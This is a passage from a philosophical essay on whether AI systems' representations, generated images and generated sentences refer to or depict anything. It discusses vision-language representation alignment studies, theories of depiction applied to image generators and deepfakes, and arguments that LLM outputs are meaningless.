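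This is a serious reply to Bender and Koller's octopus, which could know a lot about the role of coconuts in conversation without any contact with them. It is a weaker reply to premise 2, as one of Piantadosi and Hill's own examples shows. They say that the symbol AND means logical conjunction only if it interacts with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. AND gives TRUE only when both inputs are TRUE, and OR gives FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE. If we exchange TRUE with FALSE and AND with OR, every line of both tables remains correct. The roles inside the system therefore don't determine which symbol means "and". They do if we add that people assert the sentences marked TRUE, but that is a fact about how people use the symbols, which the tables don't contain.

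Piantadosi and Hill also write that the right relationships between concepts allow a person to work out what a concept refers to. A person who knows that stamps go on letters can use this to find the stamps, but only if she can already find the letters. Roles can extend reference from some concepts to others, but something else has to establish reference for the first ones. If meaning doesn't require reference, a model's concept of a cup could have a meaning even if nothing had done this. That meaning would give the model's internal states some sort of content, but it wouldn't connect them to actual cups, and the dispute about the cup on the book is largely about that connection.

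*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses conceptual role theory alongside two other replies to sceptics. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model may inherit reference from the linguistic community whose words it learned. Pavlick argues that researchers should study whether the models' representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

### Do language and vision models agree?

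Several groups have studied this empirically by comparing language models with vision models. If models trained only on text and models trained only on pictures arrange their features for cats, cups and cars in the same way, the arrangement may reflect the world more than it reflects either kind of data.

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard, made an early large comparison of vision and language models in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023). For each thing, such as a drinking fountain, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures of it and, separately, a language model's vectors for its name in many sentences. They used some of these pairs as a dictionary to find the matrix R that minimizes the total mismatch ‖RA − B‖, where A holds the picture vectors and B the word vectors. R had to preserve all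 distances, so it could only rotate or reflect the space. They then applied R to the picture vectors of things outside the dictionary and searched for the nearest vectors among those of 79,059 words and phrases.

With the best pair of models, a correct word was among the nearest 100 for about 64% of the things, compared with less than 1% for every baseline, and it was the nearest for about 5%. Larger language models did better. A dictionary of 297 pairs was enough for results well above chance, but every algorithm the researchers tried failed to find R without labelled pairs. They concluded that some reference to the world emerges from text alone, and that Bender and Koller were wrong to think that a system with text and unlabelled photographs could not connect the two.

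Given the swap, we should expect to need labelled pairs. When the four-point space is centred on the origin, the swap is a reflection, which is one of the distance-preserving maps from which R must be chosen. A researcher can use a few labels to choose between these maps, but without labels has to rely on the asymmetry of the actual spaces.

That is possible in some cases. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, searched for the one-to-one pairing that best aligns the similarities in one space with those in the other. They found non-trivial matches for many sets of items and built a simple image classifier that used no image labels or captions. This is good evidence that real feature spaces are less symmetrical than the toy space, although the experiments used small sets of categories.

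*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows why such agreement can arise. The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that models trained on different kinds of data approach a common representation of reality as they grow. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing while keeping its vectors spread out. Balestriero and LeCun consider an idealized world in which every image and every text fully determines the state of affairs behind it. They also assume that separate image and text models train on pairs of views that relate the same states in the same way, and that each training problem has a single best solution apart from rotation. They prove that the models then learn the same arrangement, up to one rotation or reflection for each model.

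Their second proposition concerns that last qualification. The average position and overall spread of unpaired data are never enough to determine which rotation connects two models. In a space of k dimensions, k suitable labelled pairs determine the rotation, and finer structure in the data may sometimes reveal it without labels. In their experiments, a small text model that had learned from pairs of descriptions of the same scene matched a vision model more closely than any language model they tested, including one over 600 times its size. When they aligned the small model with a vision model using no labelled pairs, the correct category was among its top five guesses for 64% of images from 100 categories. Earlier results with language models reached at most 56%.

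The theorem doesn't contradict premise 2, because it assumes that both kinds of data come from one world and doesn't derive which world that is from the arrangement. The experiments also include a human contribution, because although the text model never sees a picture during training, the training uses the fact that two descriptions belong to the same scene.

Researchers dispute how closely existing models agree. They commonly measure agreement by taking a photograph and its caption, finding the ten nearest photographs according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, and counting how many of these photographs and captions match. If three of the ten match, the score is 0.3. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found a score of 0.135 with a collection of 1,024 image-caption pairs, the size used in the original study of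 the hypothesis, and 0.008 with a collection of 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on similarly enlarged collections.

The small collection hides disagreements because it contains few close neighbours. Given a picture of a car, each model may return the only other car. In a large collection, the vision model may return a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently. They also compared the models' full lists of pairwise distances, a larger version of the distance table for the cat and the car. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement among vision models, and lengthening captions beyond about 250 words did not increase it further.

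They also reported that newer, stronger language models no longer agree better with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to the captions. On short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46. On detailed captions written by people, it was 0.66, and still 0.59 after the researchers cut those captions to a tenth of their length. The best agreement scores between vision and language models were just above 0.3, higher than the score for CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. Pairs of models of the same kind scored about 0.5. These results come from sets of 1,024 pairs, so they support agreement on broad categories but do not overturn Koepke and colleagues' finding about details.

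In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz argues that even perfect agreement between the vector spaces would not give a system reference. He makes three objections to Søgaard's proposal. First, the methods for aligning the spaces bring in meaning from outside, which he calls semantic contamination. This objection applies to Li and colleagues' labelled dictionary, but less clearly to matches found without one. Second, structural similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Third, the vectors lack the right history and norms to be about their supposed referents. This last objection depends on how causal and historical ties could give internal states content.

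The objection about structure follows from the argument that began with the swap. Aligning a word vector with an image vector connects two lists of numbers. If the image vector is already about cups, the alignment may make the word vector about cups too, but it cannot explain how the image vector came to be about them. Still, two models trained on different data are unlikely to agree by accident. Li and colleagues argue that the only common source is the world, while Koepke and colleagues point to overlapping data from the internet. Both explanations involve a cause outside the arrangement, so agreement between models is better evidence against premise 3, which concerns training, than against premise 2.

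### What the users of a map add

Scientific models raise the same problem. Many systems share the structure of a scale model or a set of equations, but the model is usually about only one of them. In *Modelling Nature* (2020), the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen set out what it takes for a model to represent a target. They call their account DEKI, after its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation.

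A walker's map at a scale of 1:25,000 shows how the parts fit together. Denotation makes the map a map of a particular valley, and makes two small crosses on it stand for two particular churches. A map exemplifies a property if it has that property and also draws attention to it, as a tailor's swatch does with the colour of a cloth but not with its own size. The 8 centimetres between the crosses are exemplified; the weight of the paper is not. The key translates the properties that the map exemplifies into properties that the valley might have. For distances, it is

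distance on the ground = 25,000 × distance on the map,

which turns 8 centimetres into 2 kilometres. Imputation is the step of ascribing the result to the target, here the claim that the churches are 2 kilometres apart. If they are really 2.4 kilometres apart, the map misrepresents the valley.

The map's key sets conventions as well as scale. Blue means water, whatever colour the river is, and a road drawn 1 millimetre wide may be far narrower than the 25 metres that the scale would give. No one can work out the key from the marks alone. Two crosses that put churches 2 kilometres apart at 1:25,000 would put them 4 kilometres apart at 1:50,000. If a game designer used the same sheet for an imaginary valley, the lines would stay the same, but the map would no longer represent the real place.

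In these terms, swapping the cat and the car changes only denotation. If the key translates distance into dissimilarity, everything the space imputes to the animals and vehicles is as true after the swap as before. But if the key also translates positions further to the right into greater similarity to vehicles, the swapped space represents cats as more like vehicles than cars are, which is false. The swap can produce an error only under a key that gives directions a meaning, and the distances don't supply that key.

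The user who shows a friend her desk with a generated picture supplies all four parts. She makes the picture stand for her desk, and she and her friend attend to its colours and layout but not to its size in pixels. They take red on the screen to mean a red cup, and they ascribe the arrangement to the desk. This breakdown makes premise 4 much more precise than the remark that people interpret outputs, but it doesn't show that only people can do these things. Frigg and Nguyen wanted to explain how scientists use models, so their account assumes users. Extending it to thoughts would bring back the endless chain of interpreters.

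### Two meanings of "representation"

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that when scientists use a machine learning model to learn about the world, the main obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence for the connection between the model and its target. A network that classifies photographs of skin lesions can help doctors understand melanoma, because independent evidence already links the look of a lesion to the disease. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces may also score well, but without comparable evidence, nobody knows what its success reveals about sexual orientation.

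In *Do Machine Learning Models Represent Their Targets?* (2024), Sullivan argues that machine learning models in science work like highly idealized toy models. The economist Thomas Schelling used such a model to study segregated neighbourhoods, moving coins around a board. The coins don't resemble families, but with a suitable interpretation the board can represent something about a city. Sullivan holds that a machine learning model can similarly help us learn about a target it doesn't resemble.

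If she is right, we can't deny that a network represents a cup just because its arithmetic looks nothing like one. But her examples are whole models that scientists use to investigate something. A person who generates a cup on a whim isn't investigating anything, and has no target to check the link against. Her account also leaves open whether the vectors inside the generator represent anything on their own.

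It is easy to miss that an arrangement of features does not settle what it is about, because AI researchers routinely use the word "representation" for any vector that a model computes from an input, including in the studies of language and vision models. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon report that the philosophers Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI's concept of representation differs fundamentally from those in cognitive science and the philosophy of scientific models. They say the differences concern whether a representation has semantic content, whether it can misrepresent, and how it is used.

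In the AI sense of the word, a blurred photograph of a cup has a representation as soon as a network has turned it into numbers, even if no later step in the program uses them. The resulting vector need not present the cup as being any particular way, so there may be nothing for it to get wrong. In the philosophers' sense, the vector represents the cup only if it could misrepresent it. When researchers report that a language model and a vision model have similar representations of cups, they have shown that two sets of vectors have similar arrangements. This leaves open whether either set could be wrong about a cup.

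## What makes a picture a picture of something

Putnam began *Reason, Truth and History* with an ant crawling on a patch of sand. By chance, its trail curves and crosses itself until it looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thought that most people, after a little reflection, would deny that the ant had drawn Churchill, since it had never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to draw anything.

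Like the ant, an image generator presumably has no intentions. But the ant's trail looks like Churchill by coincidence, whereas the generator's output looks like a cup because photographs of real cups shaped the network and someone asked for a cup. Whether these differences matter depends on what makes any picture a picture of something. Philosophers call representation by pictures "depiction."

### Four theories and the ant

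The simplest theory of depiction is that A depicts B if and only if A appreciably resembles B. On this theory, the trail depicts Churchill. Nelson Goodman attacked the theory in *Languages of Art* (1968), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) sets out his objections. Churchill resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he does not depict it. A good copy of the portrait depicts Churchill, even though it resembles the original, another flat piece of painted canvas, far more than it resembles him.

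Nobody had proposed this formula, and later theorists use resemblance to explain less. John Hyman separates whom a picture portrays from how it presents them. Kramskoy's 1873 portrait of Tolstoy shows a dark-haired man sitting, and Repin's 1901 portrait shows a grey-haired man standing. In Hyman's terms, the two portraits have the same reference but different senses. Resemblance explains only the sense, and does so through an object's occlusion shape, the two-dimensional cross-section of the cone of light between the object and the viewer's eye. The round rim of a cup has an elliptical occlusion shape when seen from an angle, so the part of a picture that shows the rim must also be an ellipse. This requirement comes from optics and doesn't depend on the artist's intention, so a generated picture of a cup can meet it as well as a painted one can. Hyman thinks we normally have to look to the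 artist's intention to determine the reference.

Goodman held that a picture represents an object by denoting it, as a name denotes its bearer. What the picture denotes depends only on the arrangement of colours on its surface and the conventions of its symbol system. An ant's trail presumably belongs to no symbol system, so it denotes nobody. For Goodman, pictures differ from words because pictorial systems are dense and relatively replete. A system is dense if there is a third possible picture between any two, and relatively replete if nearly everything about the marks matters, including their thickness, colour and size.

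Goodman's density requirement is a problem for generated images, because a screen with a fixed number of pixels and colours can display only finitely many images, so there isn't always a third between two others. The same is true of photographs on a phone, and people ordinarily count both as pictures. Goodman also never gave an example of a convention that links pictures to what they denote. The philosopher Richard Wollheim objected that someone who can recognise a picture of a cat, and who knows what dogs look like, can recognise a picture of a dog without learning a new convention. Knowing that *chat* is French for "cat", by contrast, doesn't help anyone understand *chien*. Finally, if the surface and the conventions alone settled whom a portrait denotes, it is hard to see how anyone could paint an inaccurate portrait of Churchill, because the painting would denote the people it happened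 to fit.

Wollheim started from the experience of looking at pictures, which he called seeing-in. The viewer is aware of the marked surface and, in the same experience, discerns something in front of it or behind it. People also see faces in stained walls, so Wollheim added a second condition. As Newall (2011), in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, formulates the theory, a surface X depicts an object Y if and only if

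1. viewers can see Y in X, and
2. X's maker intends viewers to see Y in X.

Wollheim illustrated this with an imaginary community in which someone marks a surface to get the others to see a bison. If the attempt works, seeing a bison in the surface is correct, seeing something else is incorrect, and the surface represents a bison. The ant's trail meets the first condition but not the second.

Recognition theories, which Flint Schier and Dominic Lopes developed, appeal to an ability instead of a special experience. A picture of a cup triggers the same ability that people use to recognise a cup in front of them. But a stain of the right shape can also trigger it, and the trail in the sand triggers the ability to recognise Churchill, so these theories need a second condition too. Lopes requires a picture's subject to be the source of the information in the picture, which rules out the trail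 because none of its information comes from Churchill.

### Seeing a picture correctly

Wollheim's and Lopes's second conditions each supply a standard of correctness, which makes one way of seeing a picture the right one. Newall can see a friend's face in a portrait by the Renaissance painter Pontormo, but the portrait depicts the Florentine nobleman who sat for it. Without such a standard, a theory of depiction would imply that the portrait also depicts the friend.

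Newall thinks the maker's intention sets the standard for what a handmade picture depicts. Some medical researchers have argued that Rembrandt's *Bathsheba* (1654) shows a sign of breast cancer in his companion Hendrickje Stoffels, who probably modelled for it. Even if she did have cancer, Rembrandt would have intended viewers to see the shape of the breast but not a tumour, so on Newall's account he depicted only the shape. Painters invent details, leave things out and borrow from other paintings, so a painting is an unreliable guide to anything its maker did not mean to convey.

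Photographs often show things the photographer didn't intend to include, such as a passer-by in the background. A camera that goes off by accident still takes a picture of whatever is in front of it, and if something else had been there, the photograph would have shown that instead. Newall therefore thinks the standard for photographs is causal, so a photograph depicts what was in front of the camera. He derives the standards for both photographs and paintings from one rule, which is that the standard depends on what the way a picture is made can reliably convey about its subject. He admits that this rests on tacit agreement. A community could decide by popular vote what each of its paintings depicts, but then painters could no longer use them to communicate what they meant.

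In *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, Terrone (2020) distinguishes four things that a standard of correctness can settle: what kind of thing viewers are seeing, which individual it is, which visible features really belong to it, and where and when the scene takes place, including whether it belongs to the actual world or a fictional one. For example, a black-and-white photograph shows grey faces, but viewers know not to conclude that the people were grey.

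Terrone also distinguishes an image from a picture. An image lets people see something in a marked surface, and a picture is an image with a standard of correctness. If identical twins pose in the same way against the same background, their portraits may look exactly alike. The portraits are then one image but two pictures, because each depicts a different twin. In these terms, the ant made an image but not a picture.

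### Three prompts

Goodman observed that the verb "represents" is ambiguous. In "Goya's portrait represents the Duke of Wellington", it expresses a relation between the portrait and a man. Pegasus does not exist, so "Rubens's painting represents Pegasus" can't express a relation to him and only classifies the painting as a Pegasus-picture. Similarly, something can be a cup-picture without being a picture of any particular cup.

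A user who types "a red cup on a blue book" on a whim is asking for a picture of a cup, but not of any particular cup. The result is like the drawing of a sparrow in a bird guide, which depicts no particular sparrow. Terrone says that such drawings have standards of correctness for kinds and features, but not for individuals, places or times. Something must still make it correct to see a cup in the generated image and incorrect to see, say, a small red bucket.

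In *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, Magnus (2023) asked a version of Stable Diffusion for a historically accurate portrait of Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat. The result looked broadly like Lincoln with a pom pom on the back of his head. On Wollheim's conditions, the picture depicts Lincoln because Magnus meant Lincoln and viewers can see Lincoln in it.

Suppose another user asks for "a gaunt, bearded president" and gets an identical image. If she had nobody in mind and only her intentions count, Wollheim's second condition fails and the image is just a man-picture. On the simple resemblance theory, both images depict Lincoln. Lopes's condition might give the same result, since the likeness in both may have come from photographs of Lincoln.

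In the third case, the user describes a real event wrongly. Charlotte Corday stabbed the French revolutionary Jean-Paul Marat in his bath on 13 July 1793. A user who thinks Marat was at his desk types "Marat stabbed at his desk, Paris, 1793", and the program produces a picture of a man slumped over his papers. If the picture's surface and Goodman's conventions determine what it denotes, it seems to denote nothing, because no event fits it. If the user's intention determines this, the picture is of the actual murder but depicts it wrongly. The second answer seems better, because a friend who noticed the mistake would say the picture was wrong about Marat's death, not that it accurately showed a death that never happened.

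Suppose the user makes a larger mistake. She thinks the man in the bath was Robespierre, another leader of the Revolution, and types his name instead, so the man in the image now looks like Robespierre. Lopes argued against the intentional standard with a similar case, in which an artist means to portray one person, confuses him with someone else, and makes a picture that people can recognise only as the other man. Newall replies that the artist did intend to show a man with those distinctive looks, so the picture probably depicts its subject as having them. This reply works for someone who draws a face, but less well for the user, who typed only a name, left the face to the generator, and may have no idea what Robespierre looked like.

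### Things in the picture that nobody intended

Masotti (2026), in *Depiction and synthetic images*, uses this gap between the user's intention and the result to argue against the view, held by many philosophers, that a picture depicts an object only if its maker had a relevant intention about that object's appearing in it. Masotti argues that AI-generated images are strong counterexamples.

The cup on the book provides such a counterexample if the image also has a teaspoon lying beside the book. The user did not ask for a teaspoon or think of one, and the program's developers know nothing about this image. Most people would still say that the picture shows a teaspoon. If they are right, the picture depicts something nobody intended it to depict.

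A defender of the intentional standard could reply that the image doesn't depict a teaspoon, and that people only see one in it, as they see faces in stains. But the prompt didn't mention the cup's handle, its shadow or the grain of the table either. If the image doesn't depict any of these, it depicts very little of what people see in it.

Masotti considers three ways out and finds none satisfactory:

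- A theory of depiction without intentions would avoid the original problem, but synthetic images also provide serious counterexamples to such theories, which already had well-known difficulties.
- A different theory of intentions would keep the link between depiction and intention, but he doubts that any of the candidates is plausible.
- Denying that synthetic images depict anything would avoid the counterexamples, but it has counterintuitive implications, including for ethical practices.

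The three options also differ on what is responsible for depiction. On the first, it is the picture alone if depiction depends on how the surface looks, or the machine if it depends on the process that produced the surface. On the second, people are responsible. On the third, nothing is, although viewers still see things in the images.

### Whose intention could count

The person who writes the prompt is the obvious candidate for connecting a generated picture to its subject. In *Deepfakes and depiction*, Pierini (2023) argues similarly about deepfakes, which are videos and pictures that deep learning algorithms alter or generate. He claims that a deepfake depicts its subject only insofar as its creator intends it to, because making one involves a degree of intentional control similar to that of drawing or painting. A genuine recording depicts the scene in front of the camera, whatever its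 makers had in mind. In a well-known deepfake from 2018, Barack Obama appears to speak words that the comedian Jordan Peele recorded. On Pierini's account, the video depicts Obama speaking those words because its creators intended it to, even though he never said them.

Pierini extends his claims to images from OpenAI's generator DALL-E, but how well they apply depends on how much the user controls. Someone who puts Obama's face on an actor's body has chosen the face, the gestures and the words, but a user who types seven words about a cup and a book has chosen only those two objects, their colours and their arrangement. The argument is therefore strong for the cup, the book and their positions, but it doesn't explain the teaspoon, which the user didn't choose.

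Users can increase their control by working in stages. Magnus describes how they often generate several images, choose one, revise the prompt and feed the chosen image back into the program. A user who keeps the version with the teaspoon because she likes it has arguably adopted the teaspoon as her own. She is like the photographers in an imaginary society that Newall describes, who take pictures at random and file them by what they look like. When one of them wants to depict something, she pulls out a suitable photograph and gives it a title, even if it is really a photograph of a cloud. Someone could similarly turn a photograph of the ant's trail into a picture of Churchill by captioning it "Churchill".

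Choosing an image can thus give it a subject. But it can't explain everything the image seems to depict, because a user can overlook things in an image she chooses. If a friend later points out a teaspoon she missed, she will feel that she has discovered something the picture already depicted.

Perhaps the developers' intentions fill the gap, since the developers mean the program to add suitable details. Robert Hopkins argued similarly that a camera's designer intends it to depict whatever it points at, even if it goes off by accident. Newall objects that children and people in every culture understand photographs without knowing what any designer intended. Louis Daguerre's patent for an early form of photography describes the "spontaneous reproduction" of images in the camera, but even if he had intended something else, accidental photographs would still depict what was in front of the camera.

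The same objection applies to the developers of an image generator. If they had secretly built it to test computer chips and did not care what its pictures looked like, we could still say that one of the pictures shows a teaspoon. The developers' intentions are also very general. Magnus notes that the programmers' beliefs about algorithms and data influenced his picture of Lincoln, but their beliefs about Lincoln played no more part in it than his own did.

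That leaves the photographers and artists who made the training images, whose intentions did concern particular cups and spoons. But if those intentions carried over to the generated image, it would depict huge numbers of these objects, including, say, a green mug that someone photographed for a shop's catalogue. Newall describes an older case of this kind, in which Michelangelo used drawings of a male model for the Libyan Sibyl on the Sistine Chapel ceiling. Something of the man's body probably survives in the fresco, but it would be absurd to say that the fresco depicts him.

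The makers of the training images might explain what the output depicts better as a group than individually. They showed different cups, but nearly all of them intended people to see a cup as a cup. Their combined intentions could help explain why the output is a picture of a cup and not of a small red bucket. People would then still supply the connection to the world, though they never knew their work would contribute to this image. It is doubtful that their combined intentions count as a relevant intention about the cup in the new image, because none of them had any intention about that image.

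If intentions do set the standard for generated images, viewers may have no way to recognise this. Pierini argues that the main danger of deepfakes is that viewers of a photorealistic video can no longer be sure whether it depicts a recorded scene or a creator's idea. In *The politics of past and future*, Hyska similarly distinguishes showing from telling. In her view, realistic synthetic media reduce people's ability to show one another things, although they may create new ways of telling. For example, someone can use a photograph to show a friend the cup on a desk, but can at most use a generated image to tell her that it is there.

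### Whether generated images depict at all

Alternatively, people may be wrong to think that the image depicts a teaspoon, or even a cup. Wasielewski's *What Do AI-Generated Images Want?* (2025) provides some support for this view. She argues that generated images are fundamentally abstract because they come from statistics about huge collections of images, in which no single image remains separate. In her view, the objects in them are "phantom objects" that depict no individual reference object.

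Her examples come from the image generator Midjourney. She asked for a school classroom with a hotel bed in the middle. The bed had bright blue sheets, a colourful pattern and multicoloured pillows, and looked more like a child's bed than a hotel's. Associations with children had spread from the classroom to the bed. She also asked for trick-or-treaters in Christmas costumes, which called for Christmas costumes in Halloween surroundings, but the program mixed the two holidays. One child wore what looked like a reindeer suit with orange fur, and the house behind the children had a wreath and Christmas lights.

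These mixtures are good evidence that the generator does not assemble a scene from separate, specific objects, but weaker evidence that the result depicts nothing. An orange reindeer suit is a recognisable costume, though nobody asked for an orange one. Similarly, when a painter who has seen thousands of cups paints one from imagination, her picture depicts a cup even though it shows no particular cup. Newall explains that she uses her ability to recognise cups, which she gained from the cups she has seen, to find marks that look right.

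By Goodman's distinction, if there is no particular bed for the picture to denote, it is not a picture of a bed in the relational sense. It can still be a bed-picture, and even a child's-bed-picture, which is why Wasielewski could see that the program had got the bed wrong. She is right that this image differs from a photograph of a hotel room. But anyone who used this difference to deny that generated images depict anything would also have to explain why the drawing in the bird guide depicts a sparrow.

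The ethical consequences that Masotti mentions are another reason for doubt. Suppose someone generates a realistic image of a colleague taking a bribe and sends it round the office. The colleague can complain that it is a false picture of her. If generated images depict nothing, her complaint is strictly mistaken, and she can object only that people will take the image for a picture of her. That objection may be enough to condemn whoever made the image, but it seems to miss part of what is wrong.

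### Generators and cameras

If intentions are not necessary for depiction, a theory could hold that what a picture depicts depends only on how the finished image looks. This theory handles the teaspoon easily, because the image plainly looks as if it contains one. But it wrongly counts the ant's accidental likeness as a picture of Churchill. It makes the same mistake if a generated face happens to match a stranger whose photograph was never in the training data. The theory would make the image a picture of her, even though the match is a coincidence, since nobody was thinking of her and she had no influence on the image.

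A causal theory can exclude such coincidences, and generators do have causal links to real things. Magnus asks whether these links give generated images the same access to their subjects that photographs have. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in 1984 that people literally see Lincoln when they look at a photograph of him, but not when they look at a painting. Lincoln caused the photograph mechanically, whereas a painting shows only what the painter believed or noticed about him. Walton calls photographs transparent for this reason. His critics reply that someone who sees a coffee cup can tell where it is in relation to herself, but someone looking at a photograph of Lincoln can't tell where he is. Magnus leaves that dispute open and accepts only that photographs do not depend on anyone's beliefs in the way paintings do.

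On this point, the generated Lincoln is like a photograph. The program produced the face from Magnus's prompt, so his beliefs about Lincoln's face did not affect it. Lincoln's actual face did, through the photographs in the training data. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, those photographs would have shown it, and the generated nose would probably have looked different too. The chain from Lincoln to the image is longer than for an ordinary photograph, but a longer chain can still be mechanical, as it is in a photograph of a photograph.

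Magnus thinks it would be wrong to conclude that generated images are as transparent as photographs, because of another of Walton's conditions. Walton imagined a machine that detects light from a scene and prints a description. People who read the description don't see the scene, even though the text doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about it. Walton explains this by the kinds of mistakes people make. Someone reading a description can easily confuse a house with a horse or a hearse because the words are similar, whereas someone looking at a house, or a photograph of it, is more likely to confuse it with a barn.

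Image generators can make both kinds of mistake. When Magnus changed the name in his prompt to "Ehbruham Lynkon", the program produced a man who did not look much like Lincoln and wore a more conspicuous hat. He concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs. Newer generators may correct that spelling, but a request for a crane can still return a bird when the user wanted a machine.

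This argument shows that a verbal step comes between the user and the picture, but the face could still derive from Lincoln once the program has the right name. A greater difficulty is that viewers can't tell which parts of the image derive from him. If someone pastes a photograph of a hat onto a photograph of Lincoln, each piece keeps its own mechanical link to what was photographed. The generated image has no such pieces, so no one can cut out the region that came from Lincoln.

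Magnus sets aside whether the image depicts Lincoln, so his argument does not provide a theory of depiction. It can, however, be combined with Newall's rule that the standard depends on what a method of manufacture can reliably convey. Newall wrote before text-to-image generators existed and did not discuss them, but his rule can be applied to their output. If cups generally had square rims, the training photographs would have shown square rims, and so would the generated cup. The method can therefore convey how cups look. It can also convey how handles, shadows and teaspoons look, whether or not anyone asked for them. It can't reliably convey that a particular cup once stood on a particular book, because it can produce a convincing image of this even if it never happened. The ant's trail conveys nothing about Churchill's looks, so the rule still excludes it as a picture of Churchill.

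This approach would make the generated image a depiction of a cup, a book and a teaspoon, but not of any particular ones. It gives the machine credit for depicting them, much as a camera gets credit for a passer-by the photographer did not notice. The approach is less convincing for Wasielewski's orange reindeer suit, where the method has blended two kinds of costume and does not convey how either usually looks. The approach also depends on people, because Newall's rule rests on tacit agreement about how to use each type of picture. Marchetti's *Triangulating Depiction* (2025) describes pictures as cultural products that depend on intentions, conventions and norms. People settled the main convention for photographs long ago, but they have had only a few years to settle one for generated images. Terrone argues that the standard that applies to a picture can change when a community's information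 or attitudes change.

When a picture is of a particular person or event, the machine contributes less to what the picture represents. It supplied Lincoln's face, but someone had to choose Lincoln, and if his portrait could equally pass for one of an identical twin, only that choice would settle which of them it depicts. In the image of Marat at his desk, the generator may have supplied a convincing coat and a plausible room, but the image misrepresents the real murder only because the user meant that murder and picked it out with the words in her prompt. If the same image illustrated a novel in which a man called Marat dies at his desk, there would be nothing wrong with it.

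## Whether generated sentences describe anything

A user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain, and the words "Madrid is the capital of Spain" appear on the screen. A generated picture of Lincoln is of Lincoln partly because a user chose him, but no user has to choose Madrid, since English speakers already use that name for the city. Most people would call the words on the screen a true sentence about Madrid, but some philosophers think they mean nothing.

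### Sentence meaning and speaker meaning

"Did the chatbot say that Madrid is the capital of Spain?" can be a question about what the sentence means or about what the chatbot meant by it. Sentence meaning is the content that the conventions of a language give to words in their context. Speaker meaning is what a person intends to convey by using them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means that Mary should have it at six. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago, so the nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instruction, because the sentence meant that Jane should receive her medication at seven.

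A sentence can also have a meaning even if nobody asserts it. Assertion seems to require an intention, so a chatbot without intentions would produce at most what *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) calls "quasi-assertion". People might still learn from it in the usual way, just as passengers learn from an airport announcement made by either an employee or a computer.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

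In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that generated sentences themselves mean anything. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kinds of intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions.

Their case for the first premise begins with ambiguous words. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to be talking about the equipment, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat the sentence is about, even when her listeners have good reason to choose the other. Pronouns raise the same problem.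 In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" could refer to either woman, and so could "her".

The sentence about Madrid is less obviously ambiguous, so the argument has to be more general. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and even actual conventions vary. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain, but in Canada it is about footwear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a speaker must latch on to one set of conventions, which requires beliefs and intentions, though these can be implicit. Someone who understands both meanings of "bat" has a concept for each, and her implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in the fact that a thought containing the animal concept explains what she says.

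The second premise is based on how language models work. A program first splits text into tokens, short strings of characters that it selects by frequency rather than meaning, and gives each a number. The letters of "bat" therefore get the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. Training then adjusts the model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has would be about which tokens follow which. If someone asked for directions to New York University, Sita would consult her memories of the subway, whereas the model would calculate which tokens are likely to come next.

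The point about "bat" holds only at the start of the computation, because the model then recalculates each vector using the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes occurrences of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" in a different direction from occurrences near "din" and "banging", and they cite evidence that trained models do separate such senses. The point about training is also too hasty. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against what they call the redescription fallacy of inferring from a model's training in prediction that it only predicts.

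Neither reply shows that a model has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can also still argue that a set of vectors has many possible interpretations. Two vectors may separate the two kinds of "bat" without either vector standing for an animal, just as the distances between a cat and a car did not determine which was which. But they then need the first premise to show that this matters for the meaning of the output.

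### Meaning that readers only pretend to find

Anyone who holds that the outputs are meaningless has to explain why they seem so informative. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent English speaker produced them. If ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of Sita's sentence, she might read it as being about an animal, but when pressed she would agree that the trail meant nothing. They call the meaning that readers attribute in this way "ersatz", though it can still be useful. When someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it produces a sentence containing the word "bats", readers take the word to mean the animal because that reading makes the answer relevant and likely to teach them something.

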